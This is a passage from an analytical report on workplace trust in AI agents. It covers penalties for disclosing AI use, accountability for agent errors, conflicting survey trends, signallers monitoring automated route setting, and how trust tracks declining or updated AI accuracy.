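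The payments may make the change in opinion look larger than it was. Relying on a report earns more on average than verifying it if the worker is more than two-thirds likely to be honest, since 1.50 × 2/3 = 1.00. A manager who thought that 70% of people writing their own posts were honest, and 60% of those using AI, would rely on the first group's reports and verify the second's. If many managers thought this way, a modest gap in belief would produce a large gap in behaviour. But the managers also gave AI users lower ratings on ordinary survey questions about trust, so the effect doesn't come only from the game.

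It is also easiest to doubt AI users about time, because someone who gets a post from a chatbot in two minutes has more room to exaggerate than someone who spent 20 minutes writing. A manager could suspect this without thinking less of the person in other ways. The penalty remained after the researchers accounted for how competent and professional managers thought the worker was, which fits a doubt about honesty better than a doubt about ability. That doubt may even have been accurate, and if fewer than two thirds of the AI users reported their time honestly, managers were right to check the times they reported.

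Managers couldn't see the post, so they weren't reacting to bad writing. They also had much less information than most managers have, since they knew nothing about the worker's record and couldn't see whether AI had improved the result. According to Blizovsky (2026), in the Israeli science magazine *Hayadan*, five of the six studies were games played for real money and the sixth was a field study of academic supervisors who assessed real work by their graduate students. The sixth was closer to ordinary work, but a field study can't separate the effect of AI use from other differences between students as cleanly as the games could.

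The penalty persisted when the task was unimportant and when supervisors used AI themselves. A manager can trust an AI system and still doubt what an employee says about using it, so this is not necessarily a double standard, even if managers trust AI more than their staff do. *Everyone worries Gen Z trusts AI too much* (Batchelder, 2026) reports that a third of managers and executives who use AI trust it over their own judgement, compared with 16.3% of other employees.

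Dolan and Blizovsky report that the penalty stopped being statistically significant when the organisation explicitly encouraged AI use. Merely allowing it wasn't enough. Tangermann writes that employees lose trust even in workplaces that encourage AI. That doesn't match the two fuller accounts, though a penalty too small for the experiment to detect could remain. Encouragement may work because an employee who uses AI is then doing what the organisation asked, so the manager has less reason to see this as a shortcut.

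### Disclosing AI use or hiding it

The managers in these games learned about AI use from software. In an office, managers would more often learn about it from the employee, who might expect credit for being open. Schilke and Reimann (2025), in *The transparency dilemma*, ran 13 experiments on this and found that people who disclosed their AI use were trusted less than people who didn't. The experiments had more than 5,000 participants, including students, legal analysts, hiring managers and investors, according to PsyPost's *Being honest about using AI can backfire on your credibility*. Rewording the disclosure or making it compulsory didn't remove the penalty.

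In their 2026 paper, Schilke and Reimann tried to find out why. They analysed written interviews, then ran an experiment in which participants read about someone who did or didn't disclose using AI. Disclosure made the person's way of working seem less typical, which made them seem less committed to the job, then less authentic, and then less trustworthy. The paper gives the example of a human resources manager who uses ChatGPT to shortlist job candidates. The shortlist may be good, but the team may feel that the manager has avoided a judgement that was part of the job.

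Hiding AI use is risky too. In their 2025 experiments, Schilke and Reimann found that trust fell further when a third party exposed someone's AI use than when the person disclosed it. Exposure may do more damage because it also casts doubt on earlier work, as when a manager learns that an agent wrote one report and wonders whether it wrote the previous ones.

An employee deciding whether to disclose AI use must weigh a certain small loss of trust against a possible larger one. Suppose disclosure lowers a manager's trust by 10 points, exposure lowers it by 20, and each hidden use has a 5% chance of being discovered. For a single report, hiding AI use lowers trust by an average of one point, so it looks much better than disclosing. Over 50 reports, the chance of exposure at least once is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or 92%. If each kind of loss happens only once, the average loss is about 18 points from hiding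 and still 10 from disclosing. An employee who decides separately for each report will hide AI use every time, and will probably end up worse off than one who disclosed it at the start.

Many employees prefer to hide their use of AI. Ynetnews' *Half of employees hide their use of AI from managers* cites a survey by the messaging company Slack in which 48% of workers said they did, for fear of seeming lazy or less competent. Slack's owner, Salesforce, sells AI agents and benefits if employers respond by encouraging AI. Concealment may also be worse where trust is already low. USC Marshall's *Why Are Employees Reluctant To Disclose AI Use to Their Bosses?* describes a study by Eric Anicich and Jeslyn Brouwers of how mistrust in an organisation discourages people from being open about AI. If trust falls further when someone's AI use is exposed, colleagues have even more reason to hide their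 own.

When people are penalised for disclosing that they used an agent, the organisation also loses information, which makes it harder for people to judge how far to trust the agent. A programmer who doesn't know that an agent wrote a colleague's code can't look for the mistakes that agents typically make. Managers can't learn where the agent works well if staff present its successes as their own.

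The penalty depends on how much AI someone uses and for what. HR Dive reports on a survey of 1,100 full-time American professionals about emails written with AI. More than 80% thought a supervisor who used a little AI help was sincere, but only 40% to 52% thought so if the supervisor used a lot of it. They accepted AI much more readily for routine messages, such as meeting reminders, than for praise or personal feedback. People were also more lenient about their own AI use than about a supervisor's, according to Euronews (2025). Employees who disclose their AI use may therefore not expect how others react.

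*Full Disclosure, Less Trust?*, a 2026 study of news readers, found that about two thirds preferred a detailed account of how journalists had used AI, and concluded that not every disclosure lowers trust. But news readers are judging a publication, so they have less reason than a manager to care how hard one person worked.

### Who answers for what an agent does

An agent can act without anyone choosing that particular action, whereas a person who sends AI-written text has at least chosen to send it. If the invoice agent pays the wrong supplier, the clerk may have approved the payment after only a glance, a manager may have raised the limit for unchecked payments, and someone else may have written the agent's instructions. Each can reasonably blame another. Colleagues who can't agree on who was responsible may stop trusting one another, even if the mistake was small.

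People Managing People's *Who Gets to Disagree With the Model?*, a trade article on AI in hiring, argues that most organisations can name the owner of a decision but can't show how often anyone has overruled the AI, or what happened to the person who did. An employee who has never seen a colleague overrule it safely has little reason to believe that a policy naming that owner is followed in practice. The Jerusalem Post's *The employee relied on AI and made a mistake* describes a more basic problem in Israel, where most employees use AI routinely but most organisations ignore the need for clear guidelines.

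Staff may also be blamed whether they follow an agent's advice or override it. TechRadar's *Workers are being punished for ignoring AI advice* describes research at the Frankfurt School, a German business school, which found that managers penalise workers for overriding AI advice even when the workers know better. An employee who expects this will follow advice they believe is wrong. If that advice causes a loss, the manager may ask why nobody stopped it. Following a recommendation gave Kentucky's judges some protection from blame, but it protects an office worker only if managers accept the agent's advice as an excuse.

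Responsibility is more personal when an agent speaks for someone. *Delegating (or not) to machines* (Raveendhran, Jago and colleagues, 2026) reports four studies, with 2,507 participants, on whether leaders would let an AI assistant deal with employees on their behalf. In one study, 206 American managers considered an assistant that would contact their staff regularly and collect feedback. Leaders were reluctant to use such assistants, mainly because they thought they would seem uncaring. The reluctance was specific to AI, not to delegating conversations in general, and it was strongest for sensitive subjects. The studies measured what leaders expected and were willing to do, not how employees reacted after a year of dealing with an assistant. But the employees in the email survey also wanted little AI in personal messages, so the leaders' worry seems well founded.

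### When an AI corrects an expert

An organisation might hope to protect trust by having an AI check what its experts tell clients. Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows*, tested how clients react when they see this happen. In a simulation, 157 people planned a semester's university courses with a human adviser. The adviser either worked alone, asked an AI to check the plan, or had an AI that monitored the conversation and stepped in automatically. For some participants, the adviser initially overlooked an invalid course, but everyone ended up with a correct timetable.

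Participants who saw a mistake trusted the adviser less and were less willing to use them again. The AI gained no trust for catching the mistake. How the adviser used an AI, if at all, did not significantly affect how much trust the adviser lost.

The researchers had expected the AI to reduce the loss of trust, and the averages leaned that way. Trust in the adviser fell most when the adviser worked alone and least when the AI monitored automatically. But with about 26 people in each of the six versions of the task, the experiment could reliably detect only a very large effect, of about 1.1 standard deviations, and could easily have missed a moderate one.

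Participants also saw the mistake in every version that contained one, including those without an AI, so the experiment can't show how an adviser fares when an AI reveals a mistake the client would have missed. That case matters more to staff, because without the AI they would have kept the client's trust, at least until the mistake caused a problem. Advisers who expect to lose trust every time the AI corrects them in front of clients have a reason to resist it, even though clients get better advice. The organisation could protect advisers' reputations by having the AI correct them privately, before the client sees anything, but clients would know less about how often their advisers make mistakes.

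### Trust in leaders and the use of AI

Trust between people also affects how they use AI. In *The Organizational Transmission of AI*, Makridis (2026) used repeated surveys of more than 30,000 American employees between 2023 and early 2026. Employees who said their organisation had a clear AI strategy were about 27 percentage points more likely to use AI several times a week, after accounting for differences such as age and education. Trust in leadership also predicted frequent use, but its separate effect was only 1.6 points. Some of the influence of trust may come through the strategy, because employees who trusted their leaders were more likely to think the strategy was clear.

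Trust in leaders seemed to matter more for what people got out of AI. When Makridis compared the same people over time, frequent users who trusted their leaders reported productivity gains 0.61 to 0.72 standard deviations larger. They also used AI more for learning and generating ideas and less for routine tasks. Makridis suggests that people experiment more when they don't expect a mistake to harm their careers. Employees who fear blame may keep to safe, routine uses and so learn less about what an agent can do.

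Frequent AI users in organisations without a clear strategy reported more burnout, by 0.115 standard deviations. In organisations with a clear strategy, the difference was about 0.04. Among people who changed jobs, whose surroundings changed most, the difference was 0.27 without a clear strategy and about 0.04 with one. But new jobs differ in many other ways, and someone who starts using AI may pay more attention to what the employer has said about it. Gallup, which collected the data and employs Makridis, also sells management advice, so it has a commercial interest in the finding that managers matter. All the outcomes are self-reported.

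If a company finds that people trust one another least in teams that use AI heavily and secretly, AI may have harmed their trust, or people who already distrusted their managers may have hidden their use of it. Removing the AI would help only in the first case. The company could tell the two cases apart by measuring trust before introducing an agent and giving it to some teams later than others.

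### Whether the penalty will fade

People may stop minding AI use as it becomes more common. According to Makridis, the share of employees who use AI frequently rose from under 10% in 2023 to over 27% in early 2026, and another 21% used it occasionally. If disclosing AI use lowers trust partly because using AI seems untypical, the penalty should shrink as more people use AI. The result for organisations that encourage AI also suggests that the penalty depends on local norms, which can change.

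Using AI themselves doesn't seem to stop people penalising others for it. Supervisors who used AI still penalised employees for it in the 2026 studies, and Martin Reimann reported the same for frequent users in the University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*. In the 2025 experiments, the penalty was smaller among people who liked technology and thought AI was accurate, but it didn't disappear. Schilke and Reimann wrote in the University of Arizona's *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less* (2025) that it was unclear whether the penalty would last. The simplest way to find out would be to repeat the same experiment every year with similar people, but nobody appears to have done this.

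The penalty for disclosing AI use could shrink because people who disclose nothing are trusted less. Suppose a manager trusts people who use AI 10 points less than people who don't. If the manager assumes that anyone who says nothing worked without AI, disclosure lowers trust by 10 points. Once the manager assumes that half of the people who say nothing used AI too, trust in all of them falls by 5 points, and disclosure lowers it by only 5 more. An experiment would show that the penalty had halved, although the manager had grown no more tolerant of AI. Researchers would need to track trust in people who disclose nothing as well as the gap between the two groups. This account can't be complete, because the 2025 experiments found that disclosure lowered trust even when people already knew about the AI.

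Most of the experiments also had participants make one judgement about one piece of writing, usually by a stranger. Colleagues who work together for years have other evidence about each other, such as who admits mistakes and who finishes work on time. One disclosure should therefore lower a manager's trust in a long-time colleague less than it lowered the trust of participants, who had almost no other evidence. Repeated workslop could lower the manager's trust much more, because it is itself evidence about the colleague's work.

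An agent usually keeps a log of its actions and of who approved them, so colleagues may find it easier to establish what happened than with an AI-written report that someone passed off as their own. But they still can't tell from the log whether anyone read what they approved. Trust between people is the main loss only if this kind of doubt harms organisations more than the agents' own mistakes and the abandonment of good agents. No study cited in this report has measured all three in the same organisation.

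## Is trust in AI agents rising or falling inside organisations?

Organisations use AI agents far more than they did a year or two ago, yet most surveys that report a trend show trust in them falling. In 2025, 31% of people who answered the annual survey by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer website for programmers, used agents at work. In a smaller survey from April 2026, described in Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026), 59% did. Over roughly the same period, surveys of business leaders reported large drops in trust.

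Both could be true, because people sometimes rely on systems they don't trust. But the surveys also differ in their respondents, questions and definitions of an agent, and some of the reported falls may not be falls in trust.

### What the main surveys asked

The consultancy Capgemini reported one of the largest falls, with trust in fully autonomous agents dropping from 43% to 27% in a year, according to FutureCIO's *Trust and human oversight to define the next era of agentic AI* (2025). In the same survey, 40% of organisations said they trusted agents to manage tasks and processes autonomously. The 13-point gap between that figure and the 27% is nearly as large as the 16-point fall, so a small change in wording may affect the results almost as much as a year of experience.

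Some surveys measured trust only once. Lichtenberg (2025), in *HBR*, describes one in which 6% of companies fully trusted agents to run their core business processes. Semafor's *AI deployment in businesses outpaces trust, study finds* (2026) covers a survey for the software company SAS, in which 66% of decision-makers trusted agents and about three quarters trusted generative AI, the broader group of systems that produce text, images or code. Gibson (2026), in *Trustworthy practices boost companies’ ROI in AI*, writes that trust "falls" from 76% for generative AI to 66% for agents. This compares two technologies in the same year, but it is easy to misread as a change over time.

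*The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports a comparison of July and August 2026 by VentureBeat, a technology news site. *Executives are more likely to trust AI over themselves* (Peck, 2026) covers a survey by Charter, a workplace research and media company. Stack Overflow's figures come from its *2024 Developer Survey* (2024), *Developer Survey 2025* (2025) and *Developer Survey 2026* (2026).

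| Survey | Who answered | What it asked | Result | Who ran or paid for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capgemini, published July 2025 | Business leaders worldwide | Trust in fully autonomous agents | 43% to 27% in a year | Capgemini, which sells AI consulting |
| Harvard Business Review Analytic Services, July 2025 | 603 business and technology leaders | Trust in agents to run core business processes | 6% trust them fully | Workato, which sells automation software, and Amazon Web Services |
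| VentureBeat, July and August 2026 | Readers and panel members, 140 of them in August | Whether agents may make certain live software changes without human review, now or within a year | 75% to 56% | VentureBeat |
| SAS, published September 2026 | 2,700 decision-makers in 28 countries | Trust in agents and in generative AI | 66% and 76% | SAS, which sells AI software |
| Charter, August 2026 | 5,002 American office workers who use AI | Whether they trust AI more than their own judgement | 32.8% of executives, 34.8% of managers, 16.3% of other staff | Charter |
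| Stack Overflow, 2024 | 37,302 people, mostly programmers | "How much do you trust the accuracy of the output from AI tools" | 43% trust, 30% distrust | Stack Overflow, which sells human-checked technical knowledge |
| Stack Overflow, 2025 | 33,244 people, mostly programmers | The same question | 33% trust, 46% distrust | Stack Overflow |
| Stack Overflow, 2026 | 14,304 people, mostly programmers | "How much do you trust the output from AI tools or AI agents", with new answers | 87% have "some level of trust" | Stack Overflow |

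### VentureBeat's fall in a month

VentureBeat asked about company policy. The 56% combines companies that already let agents make certain changes to live software if the changes pass automated tests (32%) with those building systems to allow this within a year (24%). A company could think highly of its agent and still not allow this because its customers insist that a person approve every change.

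An organisation could also refuse to drop human review because it doubts its tests. Plumb reports that, among respondents whose organisations test AI before release, 61% had seen an agent or AI feature pass the tests and then cause a failure that affected customers within the past year. Those organisations have a good reason to keep a human reviewer, even if the agent is usually right.

Different people answered in July and August, and all of them chose to take part. Those with the final say over buying AI made up 44% of the July sample and 53% of the August one. That change can't explain the fall, because these buyers were more permissive. In July, 88% of them allowed unreviewed changes or planned to, compared with roughly 65% of everyone else, a figure inferred from the published totals. The larger share of buyers in August should have raised the result by about two points.

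Among buyers alone, the figure dropped from 88% to 61%. Plumb sees this as a meaningful shift within the organisations surveyed, but the July and August surveys polled different buyers. The two groups also seem to have differed in more than job title, because the share using OpenAI's own tools for testing agents rose from 31% to 59% in the same month. Companies rarely adopt software that quickly, so the August sample probably contained more OpenAI customers, and it may also have contained more cautious companies. A serious incident in the news can change a company's plans within weeks, but VentureBeat would have to survey the same companies twice to detect such a change.

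### Stack Overflow's conflicting figures

Stack Overflow's full survey results show that the share of respondents who trust AI's accuracy fell from 43% in 2024 to 33% in 2025. In 2024, 2.7% highly trusted it and 40.3% somewhat trusted it, and in 2025 the figures were 3.1% and 29.6%. Stack Overflow's *Developers remain willing but reluctant to use AI* (2025) reports a fall from 40% to 29%, and the company's chief executive gave similar numbers in McKinsey's *Building trust to scale AI*. These lower figures seem to count only people who "somewhat" trust AI and leave out those who highly trust it, so 43% and 33% are the right figures to compare. The 2026 results page gives a third figure for 2025, 31%, which matches neither count.

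Even that ten-point fall may largely not be real, because the two surveys seem to have asked different groups about trust. In 2024, 60,907 people said whether they used AI tools, and about 37,600 of them did. The trust question got 37,302 answers, so Stack Overflow apparently asked only users. In 2025, 33,662 people answered the question about use and 33,244 answered the one about trust, so nearly everyone answered both, including the 21.5% who didn't use AI.

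People who avoid AI presumably trust it less than people who use it. If every non-user in 2025 distrusted it, then 42% of users trusted it and 31% distrusted it, almost exactly as in 2024. If one non-user in ten trusted it, then 39% of users did. Stack Overflow's reported drop in favourable views of AI, from 72% to 60%, has a similar weakness, because the 2024 question seems to have left out people with no plans to use AI. Stack Overflow publishes each person's answers, according to Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026), so anyone could find out whether users' views changed by comparing users in 2024 with users in 2025.

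Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026) offers a different explanation for part of the drop among students, which is that the 2025 survey added a neutral option. But the 2024 results already include a neutral option, which 27% of respondents chose.

In 2026 Stack Overflow replaced its survey's answer options on trust in AI with conditional ones and reported that the share with some trust had risen to 87%. The largest group, 48%, said they trusted AI when they could easily verify its output. A year earlier, someone with that opinion might well have chosen "somewhat distrust". If Stack Overflow had counted only those who trust AI for many tasks, it would have reported another fall, to 23%. 6.6% trusted it for important decisions at work.

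Concern about agents in particular seems to have eased. The share of respondents who strongly agreed that they worried about agents' accuracy fell from 57% in 2025 to 47% in April 2026, and the share for security and privacy fell from 56% to 44%. But the April survey had only 1,100 respondents, and a much larger share of them used agents than in 2025. Stack Overflow found that daily users worry a little less, so the change in the sample could also explain some of the apparent gain in trust.

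### Definitions and sponsors

The meaning of "agent" has also changed. Someone surveyed in 2024 may have pictured a chatbot that books meetings, but a year later they may have pictured software that can delete a database. Suppose 60% of people would trust the chatbot and 20% would trust the software. If half of respondents picture each one, measured trust is 40%. If only a fifth still picture the chatbot a year later, measured trust falls to 28%, although nobody has changed their opinion of either system. Capgemini's respondents may have been susceptible to this kind of shift, since only half of business leaders said they understood what agents can do.

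Two surveys from the summer of 2025 show how much adoption figures depend on the definition of an agent. Gartner (2025) defined fully autonomous agents as needing no human oversight, and found that 15% of 360 IT leaders were considering, piloting or deploying them. The survey that Lichtenberg describes covered systems that act with minimal supervision, and found that 9% of organisations had fully deployed agents and half were piloting or exploring them. The respondents also differed, but probably not enough to account for the gap between 15% and a combined 59%.

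Companies that sponsor surveys can influence the reported trend without falsifying anything, by choosing which questions to ask and which results to headline. SAS's *Data and AI Impact Report* (2025) warned that people trust AI because it seems human, regardless of how reliable it is, and added that agents were gaining trust. In 2026, SAS stressed that trust is lower for agents and that employees override AI that can't explain itself. SAS, which sells governance software, recommended better governance both for the excess trust it described in 2025 and for the lack of trust it described in 2026. Dynatrace's *The pulse of Agentic AI in 2026* similarly concludes that companies need "observability" tools, which monitor what software is doing and which Dynatrace sells.

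SAS tries to compare trust in AI with how much trust it deserves by calculating a "trust gap", which Campus Technology's *AI Adoption Rising, but Trust Gap Limits Impact* (2025) describes as a mismatch between people's trust in AI systems and how trustworthy those systems are. In South Africa, the gap shrank from 35.6 points to 8.1 in a year, while SAS's index of trustworthiness rose by 23.9. If the gap is simply trust minus the index, trust fell by only 3.6 points, and the rise in the index accounts for the rest of the change. But the index reflects practices such as governance and data quality, so a company could score well even if its agent pays the wrong suppliers.

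### Executives and staff

A company-wide average can hide differences in trust between groups. In Charter's survey, executives and managers were about twice as likely as other staff to trust AI more than their own judgement. The average across all 5,002 respondents, about 24%, describes neither group well and depends on how many managers took part.

Averages can hide opposite trends too. If trust rises from 60% to 75% among managers and falls from 60% to 45% among an equal number of staff, the company's average stays at 60%. But managers may give the agent wider permissions while the staff who see its mistakes grow more worried. Capgemini and SAS mostly asked leaders, and Stack Overflow mostly asked programmers, so their results could differ even if everyone surveyed worked for the same companies.

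Charter's question asks people to compare AI with themselves, so their answers depend on confidence in their own judgement as well as trust in AI. An executive who thinks AI would be right about tax law 80% of the time and they would be right 60% of the time should say yes, while a tax specialist who puts AI at 90% and themselves at 95% should say no, even though the specialist has the higher opinion of AI. Brian Elliott, who co-wrote Charter's report, told Peck that AI is good at executive summaries but less good at the specific problems staff face more often. If so, executives and staff may both be judging AI accurately for the work they do. The survey also didn't measure whether executives follow AI's advice when a decision matters.

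### Trust and behaviour in railway control rooms

Organisations can learn from what people say about trust only if it is connected to what they do. Most research on that connection comes from laboratories. An exception is *Understanding Is Key* (Balfe, Sharples and Wilson, 2018), which observed experienced British railway signallers working with Automated Route Setting. This system sets train routes according to the timetable and decides which late train should go first. Signallers monitor it and can overrule it or switch it off, but it doesn't tell them in advance which route it will set.

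The researchers observed 21 signallers for 90 minutes each, three of them twice, and recorded what they were doing every five seconds. All the signallers had used the system for at least five years. On average they spent 48% of the time only monitoring, 9% intervening and 22% on things unrelated to signalling, such as chatting or making tea. These shares varied widely, even between people doing the same job at the same time of day. Afterwards the signallers filled in a questionnaire about the system.

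Signallers who intervened least were more likely than those who intervened most to agree that "I trust ARS" and to say they understood how the system worked and why it made its decisions. But signallers who monitored a lot reported about as much trust as those who monitored little. Even the most relaxed never left their desks for as long as three minutes. Signallers have to watch the system as part of their job, whatever they think of it, but whether they intervene depends more on their opinion of what it is about to do.

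The evidence is thin. After exclusions, the study compared the eight signallers who intervened least with the five who intervened most. Of the 57 possible comparisons (19 statements for each of three kinds of behaviour), about three would look significant by chance, and the study reported nine. One signaller intervened far more on one day than on another at the same desk, though both days ran smoothly, so a 90-minute observation may not capture a person's usual behaviour. Signallers who distrusted the system may have intervened more, or those whose stretch of track had more problems may have had to intervene more and trusted the system less as a result.

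If the same pattern holds for AI agents, a company would learn more about how much staff trust an agent from how often they correct or stop it than from how long they watch it. But the signallers had years of experience with one stable system. Staff whose agent changes every few months may not know it well enough for their interventions to reflect a settled opinion.

### Why reliance can grow while trust falls

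People who use AI more often tend to trust it more. Stack Overflow's *Domain expertise still wanted* (2026) found that 47% of weekly AI users named lack of trust as a barrier to learning with AI, compared with 38% of daily users. Across a whole company, however, trust and use can still move in opposite directions.

Pressure to use AI is one reason. Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026) describes programmers being told to "get onboard or get left behind". Companies feel this pressure too. Mousicos (2026), in *Companies Are Investing in AI, Despite Trusting It Less*, covers a survey in which 63% of IT professionals reported higher spending on AI even though hesitation about it had risen by four points. The chief information officer of Riverbed, the software company that ran the survey, said everyone agrees "you can't just ignore it". SAS's *Banks expect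 to hand decisions to AI* (2026) describes banks' plans to let AI make key credit and risk decisions on its own, even when they can't explain those decisions.

Pressure to use an agent also changes who its users are. Suppose 40 of a company's 100 employees volunteer to use an agent, and 30 of them trust it. The company then makes everyone use it, and 15 of the other 60 trust it. Use rises from 40% to 100%, and trust among users falls from 75% to 45%, even though nobody has changed their mind.

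People may also keep relying on an agent they trust less because they have no good alternative. Balfe and colleagues cite experiments in which operators switched to unreliable automation when conditions became too difficult to manage by hand. Similarly, a clerk's estimate of the invoice agent's accuracy might drop from 95% to 88% in a year when the company halves the team. The clerk would still give the agent more of the work, because the remaining staff could not get through the invoices without it.

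Harder tasks can have the same effect. Suppose an agent processes 100 routine invoices a week and gets 95 right. A year later it gets 97 right, but it also handles 100 disputed invoices a week and gets 75 of those right. The agent has improved and does twice as much work, but staff now see 28 mistakes a week instead of five, and its overall success rate has fallen from 95% to 86%. Staff who judge the agent as a whole, rather than by type of task, will probably trust it less.

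Use can also grow without much trust if it spreads mainly to tasks where mistakes are easy to catch. In April 2026, 63% of Stack Overflow's respondents rarely or never let agents run entirely on their own. In the annual survey a few months later, 67% of those developing with AI used it to write code in areas they already knew, but only 20% used it to deploy, run or troubleshoot live systems. SAS found that 97.2% of users override AI's recommendations at least sometimes. Reliance on agents to act unchecked may therefore have grown much less than overall use.

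### A study that would settle the question

None of these surveys shows whether the same people came to trust the same agent more or less. The study of store managers inferred willingness from decisions to delegate, and the six-wave panel covered assistants that people had chosen themselves. To learn whether trust changed and whether the change was justified, researchers would have to follow people and their agents for at least a year, recording trust, reliance and the agent's real error rate.

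Each month, staff would estimate the agent's accuracy and their own on each kind of task. Their employer shouldn't see individual answers, since people under pressure to use AI might exaggerate their trust. The researchers would need to report results separately for executives, managers and other staff, and keep questioning people who stopped using the agent.

To measure the error rate, independent reviewers would check a random sample of the agent's work, including work nobody else had checked. By checking 200 tasks a month, they could estimate the accuracy of an agent that is right 90% of the time to within about four percentage points. Rare errors require a much larger sample. To reliably tell 99% accuracy from 98%, they would need to check around 2,300 tasks from each period. They should also run a fixed set of test tasks every month and whenever the supplier changes the model, to tell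 changes in the agent from changes in the work it is given.

Logs would record how much work people gave the agent and how often they corrected, stopped or refused it. To measure the effect of pressure to use the agent, the company could let a random half of its teams choose whether to use it. If those teams used it much less but trusted it just as much, pressure would explain much of the other teams' reliance on it.

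For an agent that stays 90% accurate all year, the results would be easy to interpret:

| Average trust over the year | What happened |
|---|---|
| Rises from 90% to 97% | Trust grew beyond what the agent had earned |
| Falls from 90% to 75% | Trust drained away although the agent worked as well as before |
| Falls from 97% to 90% | People corrected an opinion that was too high |

An ordinary survey would count both falls as a loss of trust. It would also miss any damage to trust between colleagues unless it included separate questions about it, because trust in the agent could stay at 90% all year while managers started rechecking one another's reports.

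## What happens to trust when an agent gets worse, changes or fails

Few agents stay equally accurate all year. The work gets harder, the supplier replaces the model, or the agent makes a serious mistake. To keep trusting an agent the right amount, people have to notice the change, raise their trust again if the agent recovers, and work out which other systems the failure is evidence about.

### Slow decline

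In *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, Holland, Perry and Neyedli (2024) studied whether people notice gradual changes in an automated aid's accuracy, analysing data from 80 online participants. Participants looked at 300 images of blue and orange squares and decided which colour covered more of each image. This was hard because the split was always 51 to 49. They answered, saw the aid's recommendation, and could then change their answer. For half of them, the aid's accuracy began at 50%, no better than chance, and rose by 10 points every 50 images until it reached 100%. For the other half, it began at 100% and fell to 50%.

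Participants rated their trust in the aid every ten images. These ratings didn't change detectably in either group, but reliance on the aid did. When the aid disagreed with them, participants with the improving aid became more likely to switch to its answer, and those with the declining aid became less likely to. The difference between the two trends was statistically significant, though neither trend was on its own.

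People's behaviour seems to have changed with the aid while their stated trust did not, but their reliance could have changed even if they learned nothing about the aid. Suppose a participant feels sure about half the images and gets 80% of those right, and guesses at the rest and gets 50% right. When the aid disagrees, they switch to its answer 20% of the time if they were sure and 60% if they were guessing. A useless aid disagrees equally often in both cases, so they switch 40% of the time overall. A perfect aid disagrees only when they are wrong, which is mostly when they were guessing, so they switch 49% of the time. That increase is close to the rise of about 10 points that Holland and colleagues estimated, even though this participant never changed their mind about the aid.

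Participants had little chance to notice the change, because they seem not to have learned which answers were right. They could judge the aid only by how often it agreed with them. A participant who is right 65% of the time would agree with a useless aid on 50% of images and with a perfect one on 65%. Each 10-point change in the aid's accuracy therefore changes the number of agreements in 50 images by only one or two, while chance typically changes it by three or four. A clerk who rarely finds out whether a payment was correct is in much the same position.

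Holland and colleagues based their design on an earlier experiment by Rittenberg and colleagues, in which trust fell in both groups, including the one whose aid was improving. The two experiments had different results on whether trust fell, but trust didn't rise in either as the aid got better. An agent that starts badly may therefore gain little trust by improving.

Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi (2026), in *CRiDiT*, recorded little change in trust even after sudden flaws. They built a test system that keeps running scores of how much a person trusts a chatbot and how much the chatbot deserves that trust. Fifteen people used it for hiring, financial or legal tasks, in 144 logged steps, while a hidden researcher sometimes introduced flaws into the chatbot's answers. The trust score didn't change after 16 of 25 flaws. Among participants with no financial background who did the financial tasks,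 it rose slightly on average.

This is weak evidence about people. About 85% of the trust score's weight is on whether the person accepted the answer, so someone who noticed a flaw but accepted the answer anyway would lower the score only a little. The researchers also decided how serious each flaw was, and none of the flaws developed gradually. Ding and colleagues present the results as describing their system, not its users.

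People may learn from an agent's result without changing the score they give it. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *The Belief Update Gate*, reanalysed their experiment with a simulated assistant and found that 67.3% of the time participants gave exactly the same estimate of the AI's accuracy after a result as before it. When they changed their estimate, it was by about as much as Bayes' rule prescribes. Rounding could explain some of the unchanged answers. A clerk who already trusts an agent at 90% may need to raise that by less than one point after a success, and someone who thinks in steps of five wouldn't report so small a change. A mistake calls for a much larger change, and participants were indeed more likely to change their estimate when a result was further from what they expected.

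Trust in the imagined pet-feeding robot collapsed after it stopped feeding the cat altogether, but a slow decline is easier to miss. Even a clerk who learns perfectly can miss one by comparing each month only with the month before. Suppose an agent's accuracy falls by one point a month, from 95% in January to 84% in December, and the clerk thoroughly checks 100 invoices each month. The expected number of mistakes rises from five to 16, but the chance that any month shows more mistakes than the month before is only about 55%, so the monthly count goes up and down. The chance that December shows more than January is about 99%. An office that keeps its first month's results and compares every later month with them will therefore notice a decline that month-to-month comparisons hide.

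### Updates that move the mistakes

An update can make an agent more accurate overall while making people worse at judging when to trust it. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who uses an AI system to predict which patients will return to hospital. The system is 95% accurate, and after a year the doctor has learned that its advice on elderly patients is safe to follow. The developer then installs a version that is 98% accurate but makes its mistakes on elderly patients, and the doctor continues to trust its advice on them.

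They call an update compatible with a user if the new version is right in every case where the user trusts the system and the old version was right. Since developers can't track what every user has learned, they also propose a score that ignores the user:

compatibility = cases both versions get right / cases the old version gets right.

Suppose an old invoice agent gets 900 of 1,000 invoices right. The clerk knows that the other 100 come from a few awkward suppliers and checks them all. A new version gets 950 right, but 45 of its 50 mistakes are on invoices that the old version handled correctly. It still gets 855 of the original 900 right, which is a high compatibility score of 95%, but if the clerk keeps checking only the same suppliers, 45 mistakes get through where none did before.

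Bansal and colleagues tested the effect in an online game. Players decided whether objects were defective, with advice from an AI called Marvin that was right 80% of the time. Following good advice earned four cents and following bad advice lost 16. Players could also work out the answer themselves, which was always correct but earned nothing. Marvin's mistakes followed a pattern, such as blue squares, that players could learn. Halfway through the 150 rounds, some players got an update that raised Marvin's accuracy to 85%. Players did better if the update introduced no new mistakes. If it did, they did worse than players who had received no update, at least until they had learned the new pattern. They learned it by seeing the result of every round, but few office workers see the result of every decision.

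Ordinary training doesn't prevent an updated model from getting things wrong that the old version got right. When Bansal and colleagues retrained a simple model for predicting deaths in hospital on 5,000 examples instead of 200, its predictions improved overall, but it kept only 40% of the old version's right answers. Penalising new mistakes during training preserved more of those answers, and the first gains came with little loss of performance.

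Language models have the same problem. When a new version fails a task that the old one got right, researchers call it a negative flip. *MUSCLE* (2024), which proposes a way to reduce these flips, reports negative flip rates above 60% for some updates and tasks. Flips were more common when the overall improvement was small. Some of the high rates came from summaries scored on a continuous scale, where a slight drop in quality can count as a flip.

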